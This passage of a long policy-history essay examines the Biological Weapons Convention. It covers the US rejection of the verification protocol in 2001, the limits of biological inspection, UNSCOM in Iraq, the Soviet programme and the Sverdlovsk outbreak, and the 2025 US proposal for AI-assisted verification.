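Mahley also argued that visits would expose trade secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal how large a market its owner expects, and its equipment layout can show how the company cuts costs. The composite text let companies shield this information from visitors. But Mahley thought inspectors might work it out anyway, and that a company which used these protections heavily would look as though it had something to hide. A commercial rival or hostile government could then make accusations that the company could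 refute only by revealing its secrets.

The drug industry made this argument as well. Revill and colleagues write that the powerful American pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries feared the theft of commercial information. Chemical companies also have secrets, but they had accepted inspection. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq whom Revill and colleagues quote, thinks they did so partly out of "historical guilt" over their industry's role in chemical weapons. The drug companies had no such history, and they never accepted routine monitoring.

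Supporters of inspection could therefore point to the chemical treaty as evidence that inspections need not expose trade secrets. Mahley replied that the comparison was "seriously flawed". He argued that the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants that are easy to recognise because they handle toxic and corrosive substances, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. This is a good argument that inspectors would have to cover more sites, but much weaker evidence that a visit to any one site would reveal more secrets. For that, he relied on the claim that commercially sensitive information in biology is unusually varied and often looks innocent.

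Mahley also made two complaints that had little to do with inspection. He said that parts of the text would make it hard to win the Senate's consent, and that the United States would never give up its export controls in exchange for a protocol.

### How one refusal ended the talks

Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called the American decision a "double rejection" because it rejected both the composite text and any further negotiation on the protocol. About 55 states were taking part in the talks. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that more than 50 of them had supported the composite text as the basis for a final decision in the days before Mahley spoke.

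A majority of that size would have won a vote, but the Ad Hoc Group decided by consensus, so one determined objector could stop it. Some delegates wanted to carry on without the United States. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings for many years, writes in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) that the group could have continued its work if it had not needed consensus. The group has not met since August 2001, although its mandate remains legally valid.

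Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. In May 2001 China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had called for a return to the rolling text, with all its brackets. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse any investigation on grounds of national security, and Iran indicated that there would be no protocol unless the dispute over exports was settled to its satisfaction. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, also reported suspicions that some delegations had endorsed the text in July to "score cheap points" because they expected the Americans to reject it.

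Ward is not a neutral witness, though, and he had left the delegation before the composite text appeared. He considers the spring session a deadlock, but Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, describes it as ending with applause and some sense of accomplishment. Ward also notes that China and several developing countries had attacked the chairman's compromise in the chemical weapons talks too, and settled after winning further concessions. They might have done the same in 2001, but once the United States had refused, no other government had to reveal what it would have accepted.

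### Which explanation fits best?

Doubts about whether verification is technically feasible go back the furthest. British diplomats expressed them in 1968, the first President Bush's administration in 1991, Clinton's throughout the talks, and Mahley at the end. These doubts help explain why the Convention began without inspectors and why the protocol promised less than the chemical treaty. But they hardly changed over time, so they can't explain why the United States negotiated for six years and then refused to go on.

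The same is true of the drug industry's opposition, which was not new in 2001. Commercial interest is more useful for explaining why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not. Both treaties would have sent inspectors into private companies, but only the chemical companies agreed.

Secrecy mattered to Russia as well as the United States. Russia at first wanted investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it has a veto. It later proposed to exclude evidence from defectors, who are among the people most likely to expose a hidden programme. The United States said it was protecting its defences, and Ward believes that Russia was protecting an illegal programme. Either motive leads a government to resist intrusive inspection, and outsiders can't easily tell which one it has.

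A general distrust of treaties best explains the timing. George W. Bush became president in January 2001. In March his administration abandoned the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and in December it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. Mahley denied that his government opposed multilateral agreements and listed several that it supported, including the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Revill and colleagues write that the American concerns hardly surprised other delegations, and that other major powers shared them to some extent.

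The change of president probably decided the matter, but only because the American government was already divided. Officials in Washington had argued since 1995 over whether to copy the chemical treaty or settle for something much more modest, and Ward thinks this dispute kept the United States from leading the talks. A president who favoured the protocol would still have needed Russia, China and Iran to agree to it, and then two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it.

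## Can biological activity be verified at all?

American officials objected in 1991, and again in 2001, that no inspectorate could reliably tell whether a country was making biological weapons. Part of that objection is technical, because it depends on how much inspectors could learn about a site and how often they would be wrong. It also depends on the political questions of how much certainty governments should demand and how much intrusion they should accept to get it. People easily confuse the technical and political questions, because a government that doesn't want inspectors can always say that inspection wouldn't work.

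The answer also depends on what verification means. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible. Revill and colleagues set a lower standard, which a system could meet and still miss a careful violator. They think verification should give the parties more assurance that others are complying and a prompt, impartial way to investigate suspicions.

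Revill and colleagues also distinguish investigating an alleged attack from searching for a hidden programme. An attack leaves patients, samples and a place to start, and the UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism, outside the Convention, for investigating one. A hidden programme may leave none of these, which makes searching for one harder.

### Why a visit may settle little

Nuclear inspectors measure the uranium and plutonium that a country declares and ask where any missing material went. This method fails in biology because living organisms multiply. Small quantities can matter, and a government that destroys its stock before an inspection can grow more from a sample afterward, so finding no stock is weak evidence that a country is complying with the convention.

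Specialised equipment is weak evidence of a weapons programme, since the same machines make medicines and weapons. Newer factories can also switch quickly between products, so a visit reveals less than it once did about what a plant makes the rest of the year. The National Defense University article on the treaty gap adds that the "weapon" may be a workflow of data, design tools and experiments spread across several countries, so that no single building would contain it.

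Even a complete record of what a laboratory did might not show whether it complied with the convention, because under the general purpose criterion compliance depends on what the work was for. Two laboratories could run the same experiment, one to test a vaccine and the other to find a way to defeat it. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them lies outside the experiment, in budgets, chains of command and stated purposes that don't explain the size of the facility.

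The INTENT framework, which NTI published, is meant to avoid the need to prove intent. Auditors would grade each facility on technical risk, leadership oversight, negligence and transparency, then average the grades to place it in one of four tiers. The lowest-risk tier is for open, well-run facilities. The highest-risk tier is for those with strong circumstantial evidence suggesting misuse or dangerous negligence, and being placed there could trigger a formal investigation. Governments might find a bad grade easier to accept than an accusation. But a disciplined weapons laboratory could keep much better safety records than a poor public hospital. INTENT also acknowledges that combining safety with security can blur the line between accidents and deliberate violations.

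### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose there are 10,000 dual-use sites in the world and 5 of them are doing illicit work. Inspectors visit every site and flag 80% of the illicit ones, but also 5% of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented, though 10,000 sites is probably not too high, given Mahley's estimate for the United States alone.

The inspectors would correctly flag 4 of the 5 illicit sites. They would also flag 5% of the other 9,995, or about 500. Only 4 of the roughly 504 flagged sites would be illicit. Because illicit sites are so rare, an inspection that sounds quite accurate would produce false alarms more than 99% of the time it flagged a site.

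A second source of evidence changes this a good deal. The table shows the average results under different rules for raising an alarm if analysts also check trade records, assuming that these have the same error rates and that the two sources' errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Illicit sites flagged, out of 5 | Innocent sites flagged, out of 9,995 | Share of flagged sites that are illicit |
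|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 4 | 500 | 0.8% |
| Either of two sources | 4.8 | 975 | 0.5% |
| Both of two sources | 3.2 | 25 | 11% |
| All of three sources | 2.6 | 1.2 | 67% |

Before any inspection, the odds that a given site is illicit are 1 to 1,999. An illicit site is 16 times as likely as an innocent one to be flagged (80% against 5%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 16. One flag brings them to about 1 to 125, two to about 1 to 8, and three to about 2 to 1. But requiring more sources to agree also means missing more illicit sites, almost half of them when all three sources must agree.

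This depends on the sources being independent. If inspectors and trade analysts both suspect any site that buys equipment for handling dangerous microbes, they will flag the same innocent vaccine plants, and the second flag will add almost no evidence.

A flagged site is also more likely to be illicit if intelligence guided the choice of sites than if the visit was random. As a rough illustration, suppose that intelligence has narrowed the search to 20 sites, one of which is illicit. The same imperfect inspection would then flag about one legitimate site, and a flagged site would have a 46% chance of being illicit.

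A government thinking of cheating would care about the 80% chance that inspectors flag its own site, not about the 500 innocent sites they flag elsewhere. But if nearly every alarm is false, other governments will learn to ignore alarms, and being flagged will do the cheating government little harm. Deterrence therefore requires a way to follow up alarms and clear innocent sites quickly.

### What the experts concluded in 1993

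The parties have systematically assessed ways to verify the Convention in only one group, VEREX, formally the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts (1993). It met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993, under the Hungarian chairman who later wrote the protocol's compromise text. The parties told it to consider verification only "from a scientific and technical standpoint". A working paper from the 1994 BWC Special Conference, which launched the protocol talks, describes that conference as the first chance to bring in political considerations.

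The experts looked at 21 measures. Some need no visit, such as reading scientific publications and national laws, comparing trade data, collecting declarations and taking satellite images. For others, inspectors on site might interview staff, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples or install monitoring instruments. The group judged each measure by the quality of its information, how well it could separate permitted from prohibited work, and how much it would burden science and business, among other criteria.

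The experts agreed that no single measure could determine whether a country was breaking the Convention. Some combinations could make doubts about compliance easier to resolve by focusing the search and improving the information. The experts most often recommended declarations as one part of a combination, since a declaration gives an inspector something to check. They also warned that combining measures could make some limitations worse. This happens in the invented example, where the number of false alarms nearly doubles if a flag from either source is enough to raise an alarm.

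Supporters of inspection have relied heavily on these findings, but the group made fairly modest claims. It adopted its report by consensus, which helps to explain phrases such as "useful to varying degrees". It examined only five combinations of measures, as illustrations, and acknowledged that it might have missed important interactions even in those. It noted that many measures would need agreed lists of agents, which were hard to draw up. The report's summary gives no detection rates or false-alarm rates, so it provides no real numbers to replace the invented ones. VEREX did establish that technical experts from many governments, including sceptical ones, thought some verification measures would strengthen the Convention.

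The group also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments said the access they gave had not compromised commercial confidentiality. This is useful evidence that a visit need not expose trade secrets, although the experts thought the protection of company information needed more work before everyone would agree. We can learn much less from the trials about catching cheats, because the hosts were cooperative and had no weapons programme to hide.

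### Iraq after 1991

In Iraq, inspectors faced a government that did have something to hide. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. No treaty inspectorate has had powers comparable to UNSCOM's. Its inspectors could go almost anywhere at short notice, fly over the country and question officials, and sanctions on Iraq's oil exports backed up their demands.

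Iraq at first denied having biological weapons and admitted only to a little research, which it called defensive. When inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, Iraqi officials said it was for making animal feed, and the equipment was consistent with that story. The decisive evidence against it came from foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could have needed, and officials could not explain where it had gone. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

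So inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme that a government is determined to conceal, but in Iraq it took them four years, and the most important evidence came from outside the plant. Revill and colleagues cite UNSCOM veterans who stress the value of understanding global trade and using many tools together. That fits the arithmetic above, since import records and a site visit are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Iraq was also a favourable case because inspectors were searching one country that they already strongly suspected.

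UNSCOM's inspectors were less successful at establishing that the weapons were gone. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991, but it had few records to prove this, and UNSCOM could not confirm the quantities. Few believed Iraq's claim, because it had lied for years about having had a programme. The doubts outlasted the inspections and became part of the American case for invading in 2003. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no biological weapons stockpile.

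### The British, American and Russian visits

Visits among the three countries that had sponsored the Convention had much weaker rules. In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain and described a large secret weapons programme. A British and American team visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991. At one, they found a steel chamber for explosive tests, with marks that looked like damage from fragments. Their hosts said a workman's hammer had made the marks. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but Soviet officials continued to deny it.

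After President Yeltsin's admission in 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. British and American teams went to Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams went to British and American sites, including Pfizer plants. Visits to military laboratories were supposed to follow, but the governments could not agree on terms. The arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its military laboratories, where suspicion was strongest, to visits.

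These visits produced useful information, especially for people who had already heard Pasechnik's account and knew what to look for. But they produced no finding that both sides accepted, because there was no neutral body to weigh the evidence and no agreed procedure for resolving a dispute. Visitors and hosts could examine the same dented steel and give opposite accounts of it. Better instruments would not have resolved these disagreements or given visitors access to the military sites.

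### Why could governments inspect chemical weapons?

Dual use and private ownership did not keep inspectors out of the chemical industry, so they cannot by themselves explain why biology has none.

One difference is that a chemical arsenal has to be large to matter in war, and chemicals don't reproduce. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the last of them in 2023. Inspectors can weigh such a stockpile and watch it being destroyed. To replace it, a state would need large amounts of raw material and an industrial plant, both of which are hard to hide.

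Lists also help with verification. The chemical treaty bans weapons by purpose, like the biological one, but it adds three schedules of chemicals, with amounts above which a country must declare its activities. Inspectors can therefore check amounts in most of their routine work and consider purpose only in harder cases. VEREX had trouble applying this approach to biology because, although dangerous microbes can be listed, a threshold weight means little for something that can multiply. The chemical schedules include two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, so part of what the Biological Weapons Convention bans is already under international inspection.

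The remaining differences are political. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, so the danger was recent and visible. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, so each wanted to confirm that the other did. The chemical industry also supported the treaty, while the drug industry never supported the protocol.

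Governments have also accepted flaws in the chemical system. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and gave up a declared arsenal, but a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW found its government responsible for a nerve-gas attack in 2017. No party used its right to demand a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Yet few governments concluded that chemical inspection was worthless. American officials held the biological protocol to a tougher standard when they rejected it because it would not catch determined cheats. This is partly justified, because a small undetected biological stock could do more harm than a small chemical one, but no technical study can settle how much risk is acceptable. The technical gap between the two kinds of weapon probably means that biological inspection would always give less assurance, but it doesn't explain why the Convention should have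 no inspection at all.

### Newer tools and the American AI proposal

Many of the measures that VEREX examined work better now. In the early 1990s the few commercial satellites could distinguish objects no smaller than about 5 to 10 metres, according to Revill and colleagues. Now there are hundreds of satellites, and searchable databases cover scientific papers, laws and trade. The obvious next step is to use software to analyse all the images and records.

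President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a surprise because the US government had resisted verification talks for more than two decades.

The United States has since given very little detail. In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders writes that it issued no fact sheet with the speech and submitted no working paper when the Convention's Working Group met that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, with Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as the main speaker. The US flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first of three discussion questions.

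DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace an attack, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These uses would mostly help national governments. He raised verification only in his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would ensure that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question. Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), also found many aspects unresolved, but took DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level attention.

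The idea had still not gone beyond exploratory discussion by March 2026, according to *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026). At its next full session, in August, the Working Group adopted only a brief procedural report while its main draft went through further revisions (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

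Analysts broadly agree that AI could usefully sort information and suggest where people should look. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes software that could compare a country's reports with its budgets, patents and purchasing notices in any language, and might detect that a busy laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing. A human analyst would review the flag, and a government could then ask for an explanation under Article V. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) likewise argues that people should make the final judgement about compliance, using purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit.

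The false-alarm problem would remain. In the example of 10,000 sites, a system that caught 80% of the illicit ones could wrongly flag no more than about 4 in every 10,000 innocent sites if even half of its alarms were to be correct. It would be hard to show that any system was that accurate, because there are so few confirmed weapons programmes to test it on. AI would also not automatically count as a second, independent source. If it relies on the same publications that made an analyst suspicious, it will tend to repeat the analyst's mistakes.

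The data are also incomplete. According to the Georgetown article, 113 parties filed confidence-building reports in the year it examined, but 74 of them restricted access to theirs. That leaves 39 public reports for a treaty with 189 parties. A system that relied on public data would have the most information about the most open countries and would probably flag them most often, while a secretive government would disclose little or could plant false information. The parties could agree to give the system access to the restricted reports, but those also contain only what each government chooses to declare.

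Smith and colleagues also note that the Convention has no body to receive an AI system's findings and no procedure for contesting them. Governments have not agreed on which data such a system should use or how to validate it. They argue that AI could therefore deepen disagreements about compliance. The dispute over the dented steel chamber, for example, would have been much the same if a computer had spotted the marks.

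Fluegel accepts most of the technical criticism but thinks it misses the point. He sees the speech as a rare political opportunity, because the United States had shown interest in verification and Russia, which often obstructs the Convention's work, called the proposal "brilliant". He urged diplomats to respond before the White House lost interest, and suggested starting with less contentious uses of AI, such as helping poorer countries with their reports. This is sensible diplomatic advice, but it would do little to solve the verification problem.

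The Georgetown article proposes a one-year voluntary trial using public information and the reports that countries already file. The organisers would judge the trial by whether reports became more complete, how many countries took part, and how many questions between governments it prompted and resolved. The trial could show that AI makes the existing reports more useful, but not whether it could find a weapons programme that a government had left out of them.

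## How have states behaved under a ban that nobody inspects?

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that sponsored the Convention, committed the worst known breach of it. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons programme begun in 1928. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a paper submitted to the US House of Representatives, Leitenberg (2014) dates the violation from 1975, when the treaty took effect, and says it remains unknown when, or even whether, the programme fully closed.

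### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders seem not to have believed that the United States had given up its own weapons. Christopher Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, that they regarded the treaty as a "worthless piece of paper". American agencies may have encouraged their disbelief. After November 1969 and until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing offensive work.

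Historians are unsure how much this deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the programme, thought the deception might have led the Soviet Union to make far more anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He adds that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, but those papers begin in 1986, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

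In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines but hid weapons research. The defence ministry also kept its own laboratories. Davis says civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says its staff were split about evenly between work on new weapons and work on cures or antidotes.

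Estimates of the programme's size differ by more than a factor of two. FAS's *Biological Weapons* gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 institutions, while another FAS page cites estimates of more than 40,000 workers, 9,000 of them scientists. Davis puts the peak at 50,000 or more in Biopreparat alone and adds about 15,000 in the defence ministry's laboratories. Davis's count is higher partly because it includes workshops, garages and cover operations.

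Leitenberg describes seven or eight standby Soviet factories that could together have begun making thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of an order, so the Soviet Union did not need to keep huge stocks. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and ways to deliver them. Davis writes that before 1985 missiles carrying plague could have reached other continents, but Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead and thinks the likely targets were in Europe and China. Leitenberg wrote later and had access to Soviet documents, so his account is probably more reliable.

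### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of laboratory accidents, traces the outbreak to a military site called Compound 19, where someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The Soviet government later reported 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses estimated about 105 deaths. The true figure is unknown because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

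Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The story was believable because anthrax mainly affects livestock, and people can catch it by eating infected animals. American intelligence agencies noticed nothing at first. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, analysts went back to their satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring only after British and West German newspapers reported the deaths. They found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and that the defence minister had visited the city.

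That was suggestive but not conclusive. Statecraft's *How to catch a lab leak* recounts that the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had advised against biological weapons in 1969, to help assess the explanations. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* says he was among the American scientists inclined to believe the Soviet account. In 1988 a Soviet scientist toured the United States with autopsy records and photographs to support that account.

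Meselson's team could not work in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), their paper in *Science*, plots where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running south from the military site, and animals had died further along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced.

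The map showed that there had been an accident and that the government had lied about it, but it did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention. The escaped spores may have weighed less than a gram, which a lawful experiment could have used, and officials at the site said they had been working on a vaccine. Proof of a weapons programme had to come from people who had worked in it.

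### How the secret came out

Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989, showed that the Soviet programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. In March 1990 the two governments privately asked Moscow to end it. Over about the next year, their leaders and diplomats raised it with President Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times. Leitenberg cites Soviet documents showing that Gorbachev knew about the programme while he was denying it.

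Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and supplied more detail. The same year President Yeltsin, under American pressure, admitted that the offensive programme had existed. He also promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but Leitenberg says he did neither.

The Convention contributed almost nothing to the discovery of the Soviet biological weapons programme. No government used Article VI to take the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an inquiry. The evidence came from an accident, newspapers, satellites and defectors, and the admission came only after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

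Inspectors might have missed the programme too. Davis writes that its leaders expected arms control to become more intrusive and planned small, mobile production units that inspectors could not find. Sverdlovsk is a better argument for inspection, because a team with the right to investigate suspicious outbreaks could have mapped the cases in 1979, while doctors still had their records, instead of thirteen years later. The protocol would have created that right, but Russia and China tried to remove it.

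Outsiders still know less about the defence ministry's part of the Soviet programme than about the nominally civilian part. Zilinskas points out that the defectors and other former staff described only the nominally civilian part, which was smaller and less important. Foreigners later saw inside Biopreparat's sites through Western aid to convert them to peaceful work, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

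### Accusations without a fact-finder

In 2022, the year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia used both of the Convention's formal procedures to claim that the United States was funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Ukraine and the United States replied that the laboratories did public health work, with help from an American programme that had begun by securing dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union.

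The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs says these procedures are rarely used. Russia began by asking for a consultative meeting under Article V. The parties met in Geneva in August and September, heard both sides, and reached no agreed conclusion. In October Russia complained to the Security Council, the first time any government had used Article VI, and proposed a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

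Russia had persuaded very few governments, and its evidence was weak. But the three votes against came from the accused country and two of its allies, so the vote could not reassure anyone who distrusted the laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief had told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

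The dispute was still unresolved when Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made a broader version of the charge on 9 April 2026. He accused the United States and its allies of running more than 300 secretive laboratories in Asia, Africa and Europe, and said some were using AI to develop pathogens. The Beninese newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune reports that he offered no documented evidence.

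The U.S. State Department publishes an annual report on other countries' compliance. The report covering 2024 concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes that violate the Convention, and raises concerns about China and Iran (U.S. State Department, 2025). Its findings are more detailed than Medvedev's charges. It describes costly renovation at a military institute near Moscow that once developed viruses as weapons, and notes that Russia writes "nothing new to declare" in its yearly declarations on biodefence.

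A renovated virus laboratory could also be doing defensive work, and the most important evidence may be classified. The department concedes that it has difficulty telling Iran's permitted public health and biodefence work from prohibited work. It held no talks with Russia or Iran about compliance in 2024.

Readers outside the government can't easily check such judgements or explain why they change. The edition published in 2005 named six countries under the Convention, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Cuba and Syria were on that list, but the 2025 report makes no biological finding against either. That may be because the two countries changed their behaviour or because American analysts changed their minds. FAS's *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised another edition for making accusations with little evidence.

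### Does the norm restrain governments?

Most states have probably never had a biological weapons programme. Carus (2017), in *A century of biological-weapons programs (1915–2015)*, found public evidence that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had one over that century. He warns that such information is hard to collect, even for intelligence agencies.

By two counts, biological weapons programmes seem to have spread under the Convention. Carus finds that the number of active programmes peaked in 1990, at possibly eight, fifteen years after the ban took effect. A.T. Still University, an American medical school, relays US government statements that four countries had offensive programmes when they signed and ten had them by 1989, though its list of the ten includes China twice. The later decline fits the end of the Cold War and Iraq's defeat at least as well as it fits the ban.

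The record on use is better. In slides from 2021, the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, an American defence research centre, described "very limited known use since 1945" and said that no public source reported a large programme at the time. No government says it has biological weapons or claims a right to them, whereas most nuclear powers publicly acknowledge their arsenals. Russia and the United States present their accusations as a defence of the Convention. A National Defense University article concludes that the norm against these weapons, the shared belief that no decent state has them, "still matters immensely".

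The low military value of biological weapons could also explain their absence from arsenals. The Nixon administration gave up its biological weapons partly because it saw little use for them. If generals don't want a weapon, its absence is weak evidence that a treaty restrains states.

The Soviet Union is the main evidence against this view, since it valued biological weapons enough to employ tens of thousands of people on them. Davis thinks Western governments misjudged the usefulness of these weapons because they judged weapons by the size of the explosion. Chemical weapons also count against the view. Erath (2026) points out in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that people generally think they have little military use too, yet they have killed thousands since 1993. Low value alone evidently doesn't stop governments from using a forbidden weapon. However, chemical weapons work within minutes and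 can drive people out of a town, so commanders may have uses for them that they wouldn't have for a disease.

The norm may also partly explain the low value of biological weapons. A government that must hide its weapons can't openly threaten anyone with them, which removes much of their worth as a deterrent. It must also pay for the concealment and risk exposure by a defector. This is the most plausible way for an uninspected ban to restrain governments. However, it works best on those with little interest in the weapons to begin with, and it did not stop the Soviet leadership, which accepted all these drawbacks for about two decades.

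The apparent quiet since then may also be misleading. Before Pasechnik defected, Western governments badly underestimated the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### What inspectors added under other treaties

Countries also violate treaties that have inspections. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that in 2022 the US government found that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had failed to uphold their commitments under the chemical weapons ban. That is more countries than it now accuses outright of breaking the biological ban. But a chemical attack is much easier to detect than a hidden biological programme, so we can't use these counts to judge which treaty governments obey more.

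The individual cases are more informative because they show who raised the alarm and what inspectors could do next.

| Country and weapon | What raised the alarm | What inspectors established | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Its defeat in the 1991 war | They had checked its declared sites for years and missed the secret work; with new powers, they uncovered it | They dismantled the programme |
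| North Korea, nuclear | Inspectors' own measurements in 1992 | It had separated plutonium more often than it declared | It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Iran, nuclear | An opposition group in 2002 | It had broken its obligations | Sanctions, a deal that the United States left, and war |
| Syria, chemical | Attacks on its own people | Its government used nerve gas in 2017 | Other parties suspended some of its rights in 2021 and restored them only under a later government |
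| Russia, chemical | Poisonings in 2018 and 2020 | The type of nerve agent, but not who used it | Western sanctions |

North Korea was the only case in which routine inspection raised the alarm. Inspectors' samples did not match the country's declaration of its plutonium. That kind of check is not available in biology. The failure in Iraq led the IAEA to seek wider powers, and since 1997 governments have been able to accept an additional protocol that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites.

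Inspectors have also missed chemical weapons. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, in Salisbury, England, and a woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from it. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office blames Russia for that attack and for the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent. In Syria, workers were still destroying munitions from the former government's programme in August 2026, nearly thirteen years after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and promised to give up all its chemical weapons.

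Britain also considers it highly likely that Russia poisoned Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin first found in poison dart frogs. European governments reported this at the Munich Security Conference (Giordano, 2026, *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*). If Russia did poison him this way, it violated both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, since both cover toxins, even though only the latter has inspections.

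Inspection has added even less to enforcement. The IAEA could show that North Korea was cheating but could not make it stop. Wasil and colleagues recount that the agency reported Iran was still keeping to the 2015 deal after the United States had left it. The United States restored sanctions despite the agency's findings, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. The Arms Control Association's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) reports that the parties to the nuclear treaty prepared to meet in April 2026 in the wake of an American and Israeli war against Iran.

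Inspectors have been more useful to countries that comply. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that the IAEA reached conclusions about 179 of the 190 states where it worked in 2025. For 75 of them, it concluded that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the rest, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. That assurance is limited, but it comes from a body those governments have agreed to let in, and other states don't have to rely on American intelligence.

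International inspectors can check China's compliance with the ban on chemical weapons but not with the ban on biological weapons. In 1997 China declared that it had once had a small chemical weapons programme, and the OPCW has since carried out more than 500 inspections there to verify that the programme is gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The State Department believes that China also had a biological weapons programme until at least the late 1980s, and says it has no information showing that China destroyed it. The department has raised questions about China's compliance since 1993. China has filed its yearly reports throughout but has never mentioned such a programme in them.

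## Why has the Convention been so hard to strengthen since 2001?

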